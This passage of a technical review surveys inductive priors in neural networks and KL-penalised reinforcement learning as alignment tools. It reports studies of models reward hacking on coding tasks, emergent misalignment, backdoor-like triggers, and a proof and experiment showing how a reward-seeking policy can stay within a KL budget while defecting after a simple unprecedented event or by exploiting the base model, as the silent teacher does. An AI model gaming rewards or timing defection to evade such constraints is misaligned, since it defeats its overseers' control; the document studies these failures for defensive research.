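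Stronger assumptions do allow guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies *holomorphic* functions, which have a derivative in the complex plane as well as on the real line. Their values in one region therefore constrain their values in another. For some classes of holomorphic functions, the error on new inputs falls at a known rate as training data grow, however the test inputs are distributed within a region whose size depends on how regular the true function is. The assumption may suit problems in physics, but nobody has shown that it holds for human judgements of what is safe.

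### Building the preference into the architecture

An architecture can enforce a property at every input, which a penalty can't. For any network $g$, the function $f(x)=g(x)-g(-x)$ satisfies $f(-x)=-f(x)$ everywhere, without any context points. *Odd-DC* (2025) uses this kind of constraint in simulations of deformable objects, and argues that properties encouraged by a penalty may fail outside the sampled region.

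Other architectural choices only change how strongly a network favours some functions over others. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, build on Damien Teney's finding that activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, can strengthen or weaken its preference for simple functions. They replaced the activation functions in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, with smoother ones and measured how strongly the outputs responded to an image's broad features relative to its fine detail. In one fine-tuned version of CLIP, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the activation function became smoother. The trend was less regular in a larger version.

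No single setting was best for everything. A stronger preference for simplicity was associated with better generalisation to images from a different distribution, but more complex functions were more resistant to *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, asked whether one transformer's biases suit all tasks. They replaced its activation functions and part of its attention mechanism with adjustable curves. They adjusted the curves on held-out data and shared them among several networks in training, so that the curves would not merely suit one set of weights. Then they fixed the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

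On small algorithmic tasks, networks with the new design learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster, and results varied less between random seeds. On a sequence-copying task, they also did better, though not perfectly, on sequences longer than any used to train the weights. The team adjusted the curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols but trained the weights on at most 10, so this improvement required correct answers from beyond the weights' training range.

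These designs were highly specific, and many did worse than a standard transformer on the other algorithmic tasks. For language and computer code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets. On simple children's stories, accuracy changed by 0.6 percentage points or less for ten of twelve model sizes. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers fit language fairly well and algorithmic tasks badly. They leave open whether one design could suit both. Their models are tiny compared with current language models.

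Architecture is therefore a useful lever for properties such as symmetry and smoothness, which have a mathematical form. No one has found an activation function that favours honest answers over answers that graders will like. (Changing the scale of the starting weights is less dependable still, since the standard training recipe tested by Das and colleagues removed its effect.)

### Which priors are within reach

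Regularising toward a prior over functions is most promising when we can *sample* the prior, meaning generate example functions from it. The samples can serve as training data, so we don't need a formula for their probability. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) pretrains a network to reproduce random functions from a chosen process, then uses it as a fixed starting point for a model of molecules. Running random programs with a time limit gives approximate samples even from a prior over short programs, whose exact probabilities can't be computed.

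The match will still be imperfect. Sun and colleagues tried priors over functions made of flat or straight pieces. They could sample functions from these priors but couldn't calculate how probable a given function was. The trained networks produced functions of roughly the right shape, even though their smooth activation functions don't suit sharp corners. But the functions did not seem to cover the full range of explanations the data allowed.

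Sometimes people can only *score* a function, by judging how plausible its outputs are, without being able to generate plausible functions. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_X\|p_X)=-H(q_X)-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_X(f)\big].$$

Scores that are correct only up to a constant are enough to estimate the second part. The first part, the entropy $H$, measures how varied the network's outputs are. It doesn't depend on the prior, but it is hard to estimate. Leaving it out reduces the problem to finding the single highest-scoring function, which may be unlike most functions that the prior favours.

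If people did the scoring, a training run of 100,000 steps with 100 context points per step would also need ten million human judgements. Developers would have to train another network to imitate the judges, and that network's prior would then affect the scores. Optimising against this network would also tend to find outputs that it wrongly rates as plausible.

Function-space methods cannot discover a prior that nobody can sample from or score. The reflective standard, which is what people would believe after correcting all their mistakes, is such a prior. Developers can still aim at a cruder prior, such as one that is uncertain away from the training data. Specifying that prior requires no knowledge of the right answers, but it helps only if someone acts on the uncertainty.

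An existing network can also serve as the prior. Soligo and colleagues did this with the KL penalty that kept a model trained on bad medical advice from becoming misaligned on other subjects. The questions on those subjects were, in effect, the context points. But such a penalty also preserves any faults in the original model.

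## Changing the prior through training data

Developers can change the earlier training that produced a pretrained model's faults. If they want a network to favour certain functions, and can sample such functions, they can train it on many of them before training it on the data at hand.

### Training on sampled tasks

*Meta-learning* means training a network on many tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. If the tasks come from a chosen prior, the network learns to predict roughly as a Bayesian learner with that prior would.

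Suppose each training sequence consists of tosses of a single coin. Half the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time, but the network isn't told which kind it is seeing. Of the sequences, 53% start with two heads and 42.7% start with three, so two heads are followed by a third about 81% of the time. A network trained to predict the next toss learns to give heads this probability after two heads. A Bayesian learner reaches the same prediction by calculating that, after two heads, the coin has a 76.4% probability of being biased. Its probability of heads on the next toss is therefore $0.764\times0.9+0.236\times0.5$, or about 81%.

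The same holds for any set of tasks. Let $w_\nu$ be the prior weight of task $\nu$, and let $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ be the resulting mixture. The average loss of a network $\rho$ on sequences drawn this way is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ doesn't depend on the network, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero when $\rho$ equals the mixture. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network does the Bayesian updating in its activations as it reads a sequence. This result assumes the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that the optimiser finds it.

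Another form of meta-learning, *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), looks for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary training. The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes these starting weights as the learned prior.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff induction by training them on the outputs of random programs. Random sampling produces any particular short program more often than a long one, so the data are weighted towards short programs. To keep the computation finite, they ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and stopped it after 256 output symbols. They trained each network for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences.

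The clearest result comes from a simpler data source, for which the exact Bayesian prediction can be calculated. It generates sequences of bits in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter varies. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, both matched the exact Bayesian predictor on 6,000 new sequences.

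Program outputs have no such standard, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the team instead used an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, but the team calls it loose. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, as a learner with this prior should. Transformers trained on program outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings.

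When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the transformers failed on both the bit sequences and the algorithmic tasks. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal predictors.

Most random programs do nothing interesting, but the team got 137 times as many interesting ones by changing how they sampled programs. They proved that the prior stays universal after this kind of change under mild conditions, mainly that every possible beginning of a program keeps some probability. Developers can therefore choose which programs are common without losing universality, and random programs aren't an obvious choice for a network meant to help people. Books and conversations suit that purpose better, as the team acknowledges, because people wrote them.

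### Distilling a prior over languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) chose a much narrower prior. Their tasks were *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". A probabilistic model built the rules from a small set of operations and made rules with fewer operations more probable. They then trained an LSTM with 25,000 rounds of MAML, each on a newly sampled language.

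They tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen during meta-learning. It needed about as few examples as an earlier Bayesian program designed for the same languages, while an identical network without meta-learning needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days.

The benefit for English was smaller. The researchers trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Meta-learning lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the data, the drop was larger, from 57.4 to 51.2, which fits the rule that a prior matters most when data are scarce. Meta-learning also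 helped the network handle repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) disputes that the network acquired the Bayesian prior. It points out that MAML changes only the starting weights, and that training on each new language still minimises the ordinary loss. In the settings it examines, the original experiment trained on each language for at most 15 passes through the data. A Bayesian learner does not get worse with more computation, but when training continued for about 50 passes, the network's loss on new strings rose as its training loss fell, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

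They also object to the original measure of success, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. They tested the network on a language in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's, and recorded the longest run of A's for which it predicted the end of the string correctly:

| Training strings | Longest run of A's in training | Score on the 25 most common strings | Longest run handled correctly |
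|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian program learned the exact rule, which works for strings of any length. The network scored perfectly on common strings but began to miscount at around 40, and more data didn't help much. An LSTM can represent an exact counter, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle.

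The table also shows that the network could count to 51 after seeing ten strings with no more than four A's, so meta-learning had clearly given it something useful. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that this is a set of reusable mechanisms, such as counters, and not a preference for simple rules. They found that meta-learning on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000, which we would not expect if the network were learning the distribution of languages.

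Training on formal languages first can also help, without MAML. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu and colleagues (2025) briefly trained transformers on formal languages before English. Languages with nested dependencies, like matching brackets, worked best. With this step, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer training tokens in total to reach the same loss on natural language as a model without it. Some attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that formed during the formal-language training remained important for English grammar. This again suggests that part of what carries over from the formal languages is machinery.

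It matters for safety whether a network acquires a preference for simple rules or a counter, because the preference would affect its behaviour on every new task, whereas the counter helps only where counting is useful.

### Errors on rare tasks

The counting failure occurred where training had almost no influence. In the language of A's and B's, about one string in five million has more than 38 A's, so getting all of them wrong barely raises a network's average loss.

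Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how bad such errors can be. Suppose a network's average loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal mixture's. They prove that its total squared prediction error on a task with prior weight $w$ is at most of order

$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}.$$

The ideal mixture has only the first term. Averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, the network's extra error is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. But a task with a weight of one in a million can have an extra error of around a million times $\eta$. Li and Teng show that no better guarantee is possible in general. (They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

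For example, a task might have a weight of one in a million and always produce the same sequence, with an opening that no other task produces. A network could match the ideal predictor exactly, except that its first 10,000 predictions after this opening are coin flips. Each coin flip adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs once in a million sequences, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the rare task, however, the network guesses 10,000 times in a row, whereas the ideal predictor would lose only about 20 bits in total.

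Testing on more tasks from the same prior is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a test of 100,000 sampled tasks would miss this task about 90% of the time. The opening works like the trigger of a deceptive model, although here the network is only guessing.

The proof constructs these worst cases deliberately, so they don't show that real networks make such errors, only that a close match to the prior on average can't rule them out. The guarantee also gets much worse if people care about a different prior from the one used in training, even when the change adds only a few bits to an ideal learner's loss. Suppose the description lengths of any computable source in two programming languages differ by at most 20 bits. Switching from one language's prior to the other's can then multiply $\eta$ by up to $4^{20}$, or about a trillion.

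Developers can reduce the danger by sampling important tasks more often. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of tasks, the second term for the family as a whole becomes $\eta/\lambda$. Raising the family's share from one in a million to 1% reduces this term from $1{,}000{,}000\,\eta$ to $100\,\eta$, provided the network approximates the new mixture as closely as it did the old one.

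The same formula applies to fine-tuning that mixes new data with some of the old. If a tenth of the data is new, the terms are $10\,\eta$ for the new tasks and about $1.1\,\eta$ for the old ones. But developers have to know which tasks need protection. The guarantee also covers only the average over a family of tasks, so the model can still perform badly on a rare task within it.

### Descriptions of AI in pretraining text

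Ordinary pretraining text also works as a collection of sampled tasks. A novelist, a fraudster and a careful doctor would continue the same opening in different ways, so a model has to infer what kind of person is writing to predict the text. How often each kind of writer appears in the training data influences the probability the model assigns to it. When developers later train the model to play an AI assistant, its predictions about how AI systems behave may depend on what people have written about them.

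Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

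This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers controlled the pretraining text. The effect was large before post-training, but frontier models are far bigger and go through much more post-training, which might reduce it further. A better prior also doesn't protect a model from all later data, since narrow fine-tuning still caused emergent misalignment in these models.

The stage of training at which developers add such text may also matter. AISI cites evidence that early training can shape a network's inductive biases irreversibly, much as some abilities in animals develop only during a critical period, but notes that nobody has investigated this systematically. If a network's values also had a critical period, changing the pretraining text could shape them in ways that later fine-tuning could not.

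Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) gives a broader explanation of why pretraining text matters. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. This would explain why narrow training can change behaviour broadly, since an example that makes one trait more likely also makes the traits that usually accompany it more likely.

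Li, Dai and colleagues found evidence against a single persona, so the account is probably too simple if it means that every kind of misalignment comes from one bad character. A version with many partly overlapping characters fits that evidence better but makes less definite predictions.

### Changing what flawed examples imply

If examples are evidence about a character, developers may be able to keep a flawed example and change what it implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a malicious assistant a prior probability of 1% and a helpful one 99%. A malicious assistant would insert a security flaw into a user's code 50% of the time, and a helpful one 0.1% of the time, by mistake. After a single example of insecure code, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

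$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.001}\approx83\%.$$

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, and that a helpful assistant would also provide it 50% of the time. The example no longer distinguishes the two characters, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. This matches Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which training on requested insecure code was harmless.

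*Inoculation prompting* uses this effect deliberately. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction already made Spanish answers likely during training, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish by default.

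*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) applied the method to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Telling the models in training that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment on other tasks by 75% to 90%, although they still cheated in more than 99% of cases. The models also learn to misbehave when prompted to, so a similar prompt in deployment may bring the behaviour back. Developers can only write the instruction if they know what is wrong with their data.

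*Concept ablation fine-tuning* changes the network's internal activations during training instead of the prompts. Researchers first find a direction $v$ in the activations that represents an unwanted concept. They then replace each activation $h$ with

$$h-(h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1. This removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Fine-tuning can't improve the model's answers by making more use of a concept that has been removed, so it has to find another way to fit the data. Once training ends, the researchers stop removing the concept.

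In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used concept ablation when fine-tuning models on insecure code and reduced misaligned answers about tenfold. The models still learned the coding task. The team did not change the training data or need examples of good behaviour on other subjects.

Success depends on finding the right directions. Removing a direction that looks harmful can make behaviour worse. This happened when Li, Dai and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, although they removed it after training rather than during it. A network might also represent the same concept along several directions and use one that the researchers missed.

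Both methods rely on the model's existing concepts. Inoculation prompting works only if the model treats the instruction as an explanation for the behaviour, and concept ablation works only if someone can identify a direction for the unwanted concept. They use the pretrained prior more carefully, whereas alignment pretraining is meant to change it.

### Why experience alone cannot supply a prior

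All these methods require people to choose the tasks or documents. A learner that begins with no preferences cannot instead discover the right prior from its own record on past problems, because the counting argument from the modulo-19 example applies to whole problems as well as to single inputs, as Ebtekar and colleagues show.

Suppose a learner faces $N$ problems, each of which is an unknown function with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs. There are $k^n$ such functions. After the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first $m$ problems, the number of ways to fill in the rest is

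$$k^{(N-m)n}.$$

Exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of these assign any given function to the next problem, so every function is still equally common. For example, with two inputs and two outputs, there are four possible functions. If "copy the input" solved the first nine of ten problems, four complete histories remain, and it solves the tenth problem in one of them. A learner that started by weighting all histories equally would therefore give "copy the input" a 25% probability of solving the tenth problem, the same as before it saw the first nine.

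To learn from the nine successes, a learner must already favour the possibility that problems resemble one another. This preference is a prior over priors, which statisticians call a *hyperprior*. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal version that learns which universal prior suits its data. Like ordinary Solomonoff induction, this version is uncomputable, and someone still has to specify the hyperprior.

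The theorem doesn't rule out useful meta-learning, because real networks never start from an even weighting. Their architecture and optimiser make some relationships between tasks easier to learn than others, and experience can then refine this initial bias. Evolution also started with a helpful bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that simple molecular machines may have been common when life began, so the functions that simple circuits compute would have appeared more often than others.

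The theorem rules out using a record of success as the only reason to trust a prior. If a developer's pretraining method has produced fifty well-behaved models, expecting the fifty-first to behave well requires assuming that it resembles the others in the ways that matter. That assumption is reasonable for another model of similar size and training, but much less certain for the first model to recognise when people are testing it.

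## Using a language model as the prior in reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model is a prior over answers because it gives every possible text some probability. In reinforcement learning, the model acts as a *policy* that produces answers, a *reward* function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward often comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, an arrangement called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To stop training from changing the policy too much, developers can penalise its KL divergence from the original model, called the *base policy*.

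### What the penalty does to each answer

Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the base policy's probability of the answer $x$, and $r(x)$ for that answer's reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside its logarithm gives

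$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales.

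For example, a bad answer has a base probability of 0.001, and the reward function wrongly scores it 1 point higher than all the others. With $\beta=0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.001\times e^{10}}{0.001\times e^{10}+0.999}\approx0.957.$$

The divergence from the base policy is about 6.4 nats, so the penalty is 0.64 points, while the average reward rises by 0.96. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

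| $\beta$ | Final probability of the bad answer | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 6.9 |

The divergence can't exceed $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, which is its value when the policy always gives an answer whose base probability is 0.001. For an answer with a base probability of one in a billion, the limit is 20.7 nats. The maximum penalty for a behaviour therefore depends on how unlikely the base policy is to produce it.

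In a task with many steps, the same formula applies at each step, with the reward replaced by the best total still achievable, counting later rewards and penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the matching identity: a policy's shortfall from the best possible score is $\beta$ times the expected sum, over all steps, of its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A policy can therefore offset a larger divergence at some steps with a smaller one at others.

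### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes's rule, with the base policy as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. To make this exact, they assume that rewards are never above zero and treat $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the probability that the text is good. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta=1$, the best policy is the base policy's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

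Bayes's rule gives the same result for the earlier example. If the bad answer scores 0 and every other answer scores −1, their likelihoods are 1 and $e^{-10}$ respectively, and the bad answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.957.

On this reading, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises every likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had given the same verdict. If the verdict came from one network with its own systematic errors, the update is far too confident.

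The Bayesian reading also explains why developers need the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy produces the single highest-scoring answer every time, which Korbak and colleagues call *distribution collapse*. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which models trained for reward alone lost fluency or variety. Other methods that train a model towards a target distribution avoid the collapse without maximising a reward, so they conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence. They recommend that developers first specify the distribution they want, then choose a way to approximate it. For a model that never curses, for example, the target could give zero probability to every text with a curse word and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. Developers could train towards that target or discard the model's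 unacceptable answers.

A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post about the same idea, calls staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and would prefer to work out what people care about and optimise that. For example, if someone wants ten varied answers, there is no reason to expect web text to be a good guide to how varied they should be.

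The commenter is right that a base model has no special authority. But people specify rewards badly, and a base model supplies some of what the reward leaves out. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy, and that human raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time in two well-known projects. They also admit that their account does not yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

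### When the base policy only predicts people

If the base policy were a group of trusted people, the penalty would give strong protection. Anything they would never do would have zero probability, so a policy that did it even occasionally would have infinite divergence. But a language model only predicts what people would do, and *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference can remove the protection.

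For example, a model of the hospital's pharmacists is trained on records that contain no prescriptions dated 2030 or later. The records fit both "pharmacists check every dose" and "pharmacists check every dose until the end of 2029 and approve everything from then on". If the additional clause takes 30 bits to specify, the second hypothesis has about a billionth of the first one's weight, so it hardly affects the model's forecasts. But if developers then train a policy on a reward for fast approvals, the policy can approve everything from 2030 onwards while diverging from the model by at most 30 bits in total, or about 21 nats. This limit holds even for a whole year of approvals, because each approval raises the probability that the model assigns to the next.

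The general proof applies to an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction to predict people's actions. It goes as follows:

1. Take any program $s$ that might describe the people, and a simple event $E$ that has never happened.
2. Write a modified program $s'$ that behaves like $s$ until $E$ happens and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The modified program is longer by at most $k$ bits, the cost of describing $E$, the reward function and the switch. It therefore has at least $2^{-k}$ times the prior weight of $s$.
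4. Since $E$ has not happened before, $s$ and $s'$ have made identical predictions so far. The data leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
5. Do this for every program. When $E$ happens, the modified programs together have at least $2^{-k}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the high-reward policy.

So the imitator $\xi$ gives any sequence of later actions at least $2^{-k}$ times the probability that the high-reward policy $\pi$ gives it, and

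$$D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le k=K(E)+K(U)+K(u)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $K(E)$, $K(U)$ and $K(u)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the event, the reward function and the amount of reward to aim for, and $d$ is a constant. This sum is in bits because the program weights are powers of 2. Multiplying it by $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) converts it to nats, so 50 bits is about 35 nats.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts, or on what the people would really do after $E$. It follows from the same inequality that limits a mixture's total prediction error. A mixture predicts well because it always keeps some weight on every hypothesis, but this also lets a reward-seeking policy follow whichever hypothesis yields the most reward.

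The result doesn't show that the high-reward policy is harmful. The policy is harmful only if the reward differs, at least occasionally, from what its designers want. If the reward were right in every situation, a weak constraint would do no damage.

### Why more data help so slowly

More data make the imitator better at predicting people in familiar situations, but they can't provide evidence against a program that differs only after $E$. The 100-bit rival kept its advantage over the true program for the same reason. That example required the learner to be unlucky enough to favour the wrong program, but optimisation can make a rival's behaviour nearly certain even if the rival has only $2^{-50}$ of the weight.

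Data help only when simple events occur in them. Once $E$ has happened and people have behaved normally, the programs that switch at $E$ lose their weight, but plenty of simple events are still to come. One is "step number $T$ has arrived", which takes few bits to describe when $T$ is a round number such as $10^{15}$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

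A policy that does not need to act soon can therefore imitate people faithfully, use almost none of its permitted divergence from the prior, and keep the rest for the next simple event. Measuring the divergence before that event would reveal nothing wrong.

The concern with unprecedented events goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which studied how an agent could avoid failures that nobody has listed in advance.

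### Why the direction of the divergence matters

RLHF penalises $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with the trained policy first. If the base policy never takes some action and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time, this divergence is infinite. The reverse, $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is about 0.01 nats, because it penalises a policy for failing to do things the base policy does. It would therefore be a poor way to rule out new behaviour.

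Cohen and colleagues also consider *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 1% would let a policy take a forbidden action 1% of the time. They prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. If maximising the reward is what makes a policy dangerous, this is the worst possible change, and it happens even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. KL divergence is the better choice, provided that the base policy rules out bad behaviour.

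A policy can have a small divergence from a pretrained model without staying close to the people it is supposed to resemble, because pretraining minimises the divergence in the other order, from people to the model. If people never do something and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the model's loss is only 0.001 nats higher than it could be. A policy that always does it has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from people.

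### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. In their experiment, a policy plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, plays the student and is also the teacher's base policy. A small network rates how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward is the sum of these ratings. Each conversation ends after 256 tokens.

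They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was too strong for the teacher to learn anything. So they built a policy network with a strict limit on its total divergence per conversation. They trained it three times with a limit of 20 nats and four times with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward than the others.

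With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. The teacher used most of the nats in the first few turns. After several silent turns, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more silence, so continuing uses almost no more nats. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which likewise used nats only once and made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough for the change in spacing and was only moderately successful at producing silence.

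GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. It also judged the untrained model more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policy in 96% of comparisons.

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total limit halves the average divergence per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20. Once a policy has used the divergence needed to switch, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit.

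A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was further from real people than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. They did not measure this, though, so it is a guess about human conversation.

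The experiment confirms that a policy can exploit a base model's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It does not test the rest of the theorem, because nothing unprecedented happened in these conversations, and because the proof relies on the policy being simple *because* it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. A silent teacher is also a mild failure and easy to notice. The result comes from one base model, one reward and a few training runs, with only one trainable layer in the part of the network that chose the teacher's words.

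### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". For this they use a cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It is meant for situations where the learner can't start again after a mistake, whereas most theory of imitation learning assumes that it can.

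At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the person it imitates by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

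If one hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to approving a prescription and 10% to rejecting it, and another assigns 70% and 30%, the imitator approves with probability 70%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks a pharmacist with the remaining 20%. In the 2030 example, one hypothesis might assign probability 1 to pharmacists rejecting an overdose, while another assigns probability 1 to their approving it. The lowest probability for each action is then zero, so the imitator always asks.

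This restores the protection if the true description of the person is among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps. The imitator then gives each action no more probability than the person does, so a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person. A policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. For the imitator to keep the true description throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ must be less than $\delta$ times that description's prior weight.

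Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible agents. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average and never lost a client. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those.

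They also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite total, however long the imitator runs, so it can't keep asking 10% of the time forever. But the number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability at step $t$ fell as $t^{-0.4}$, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

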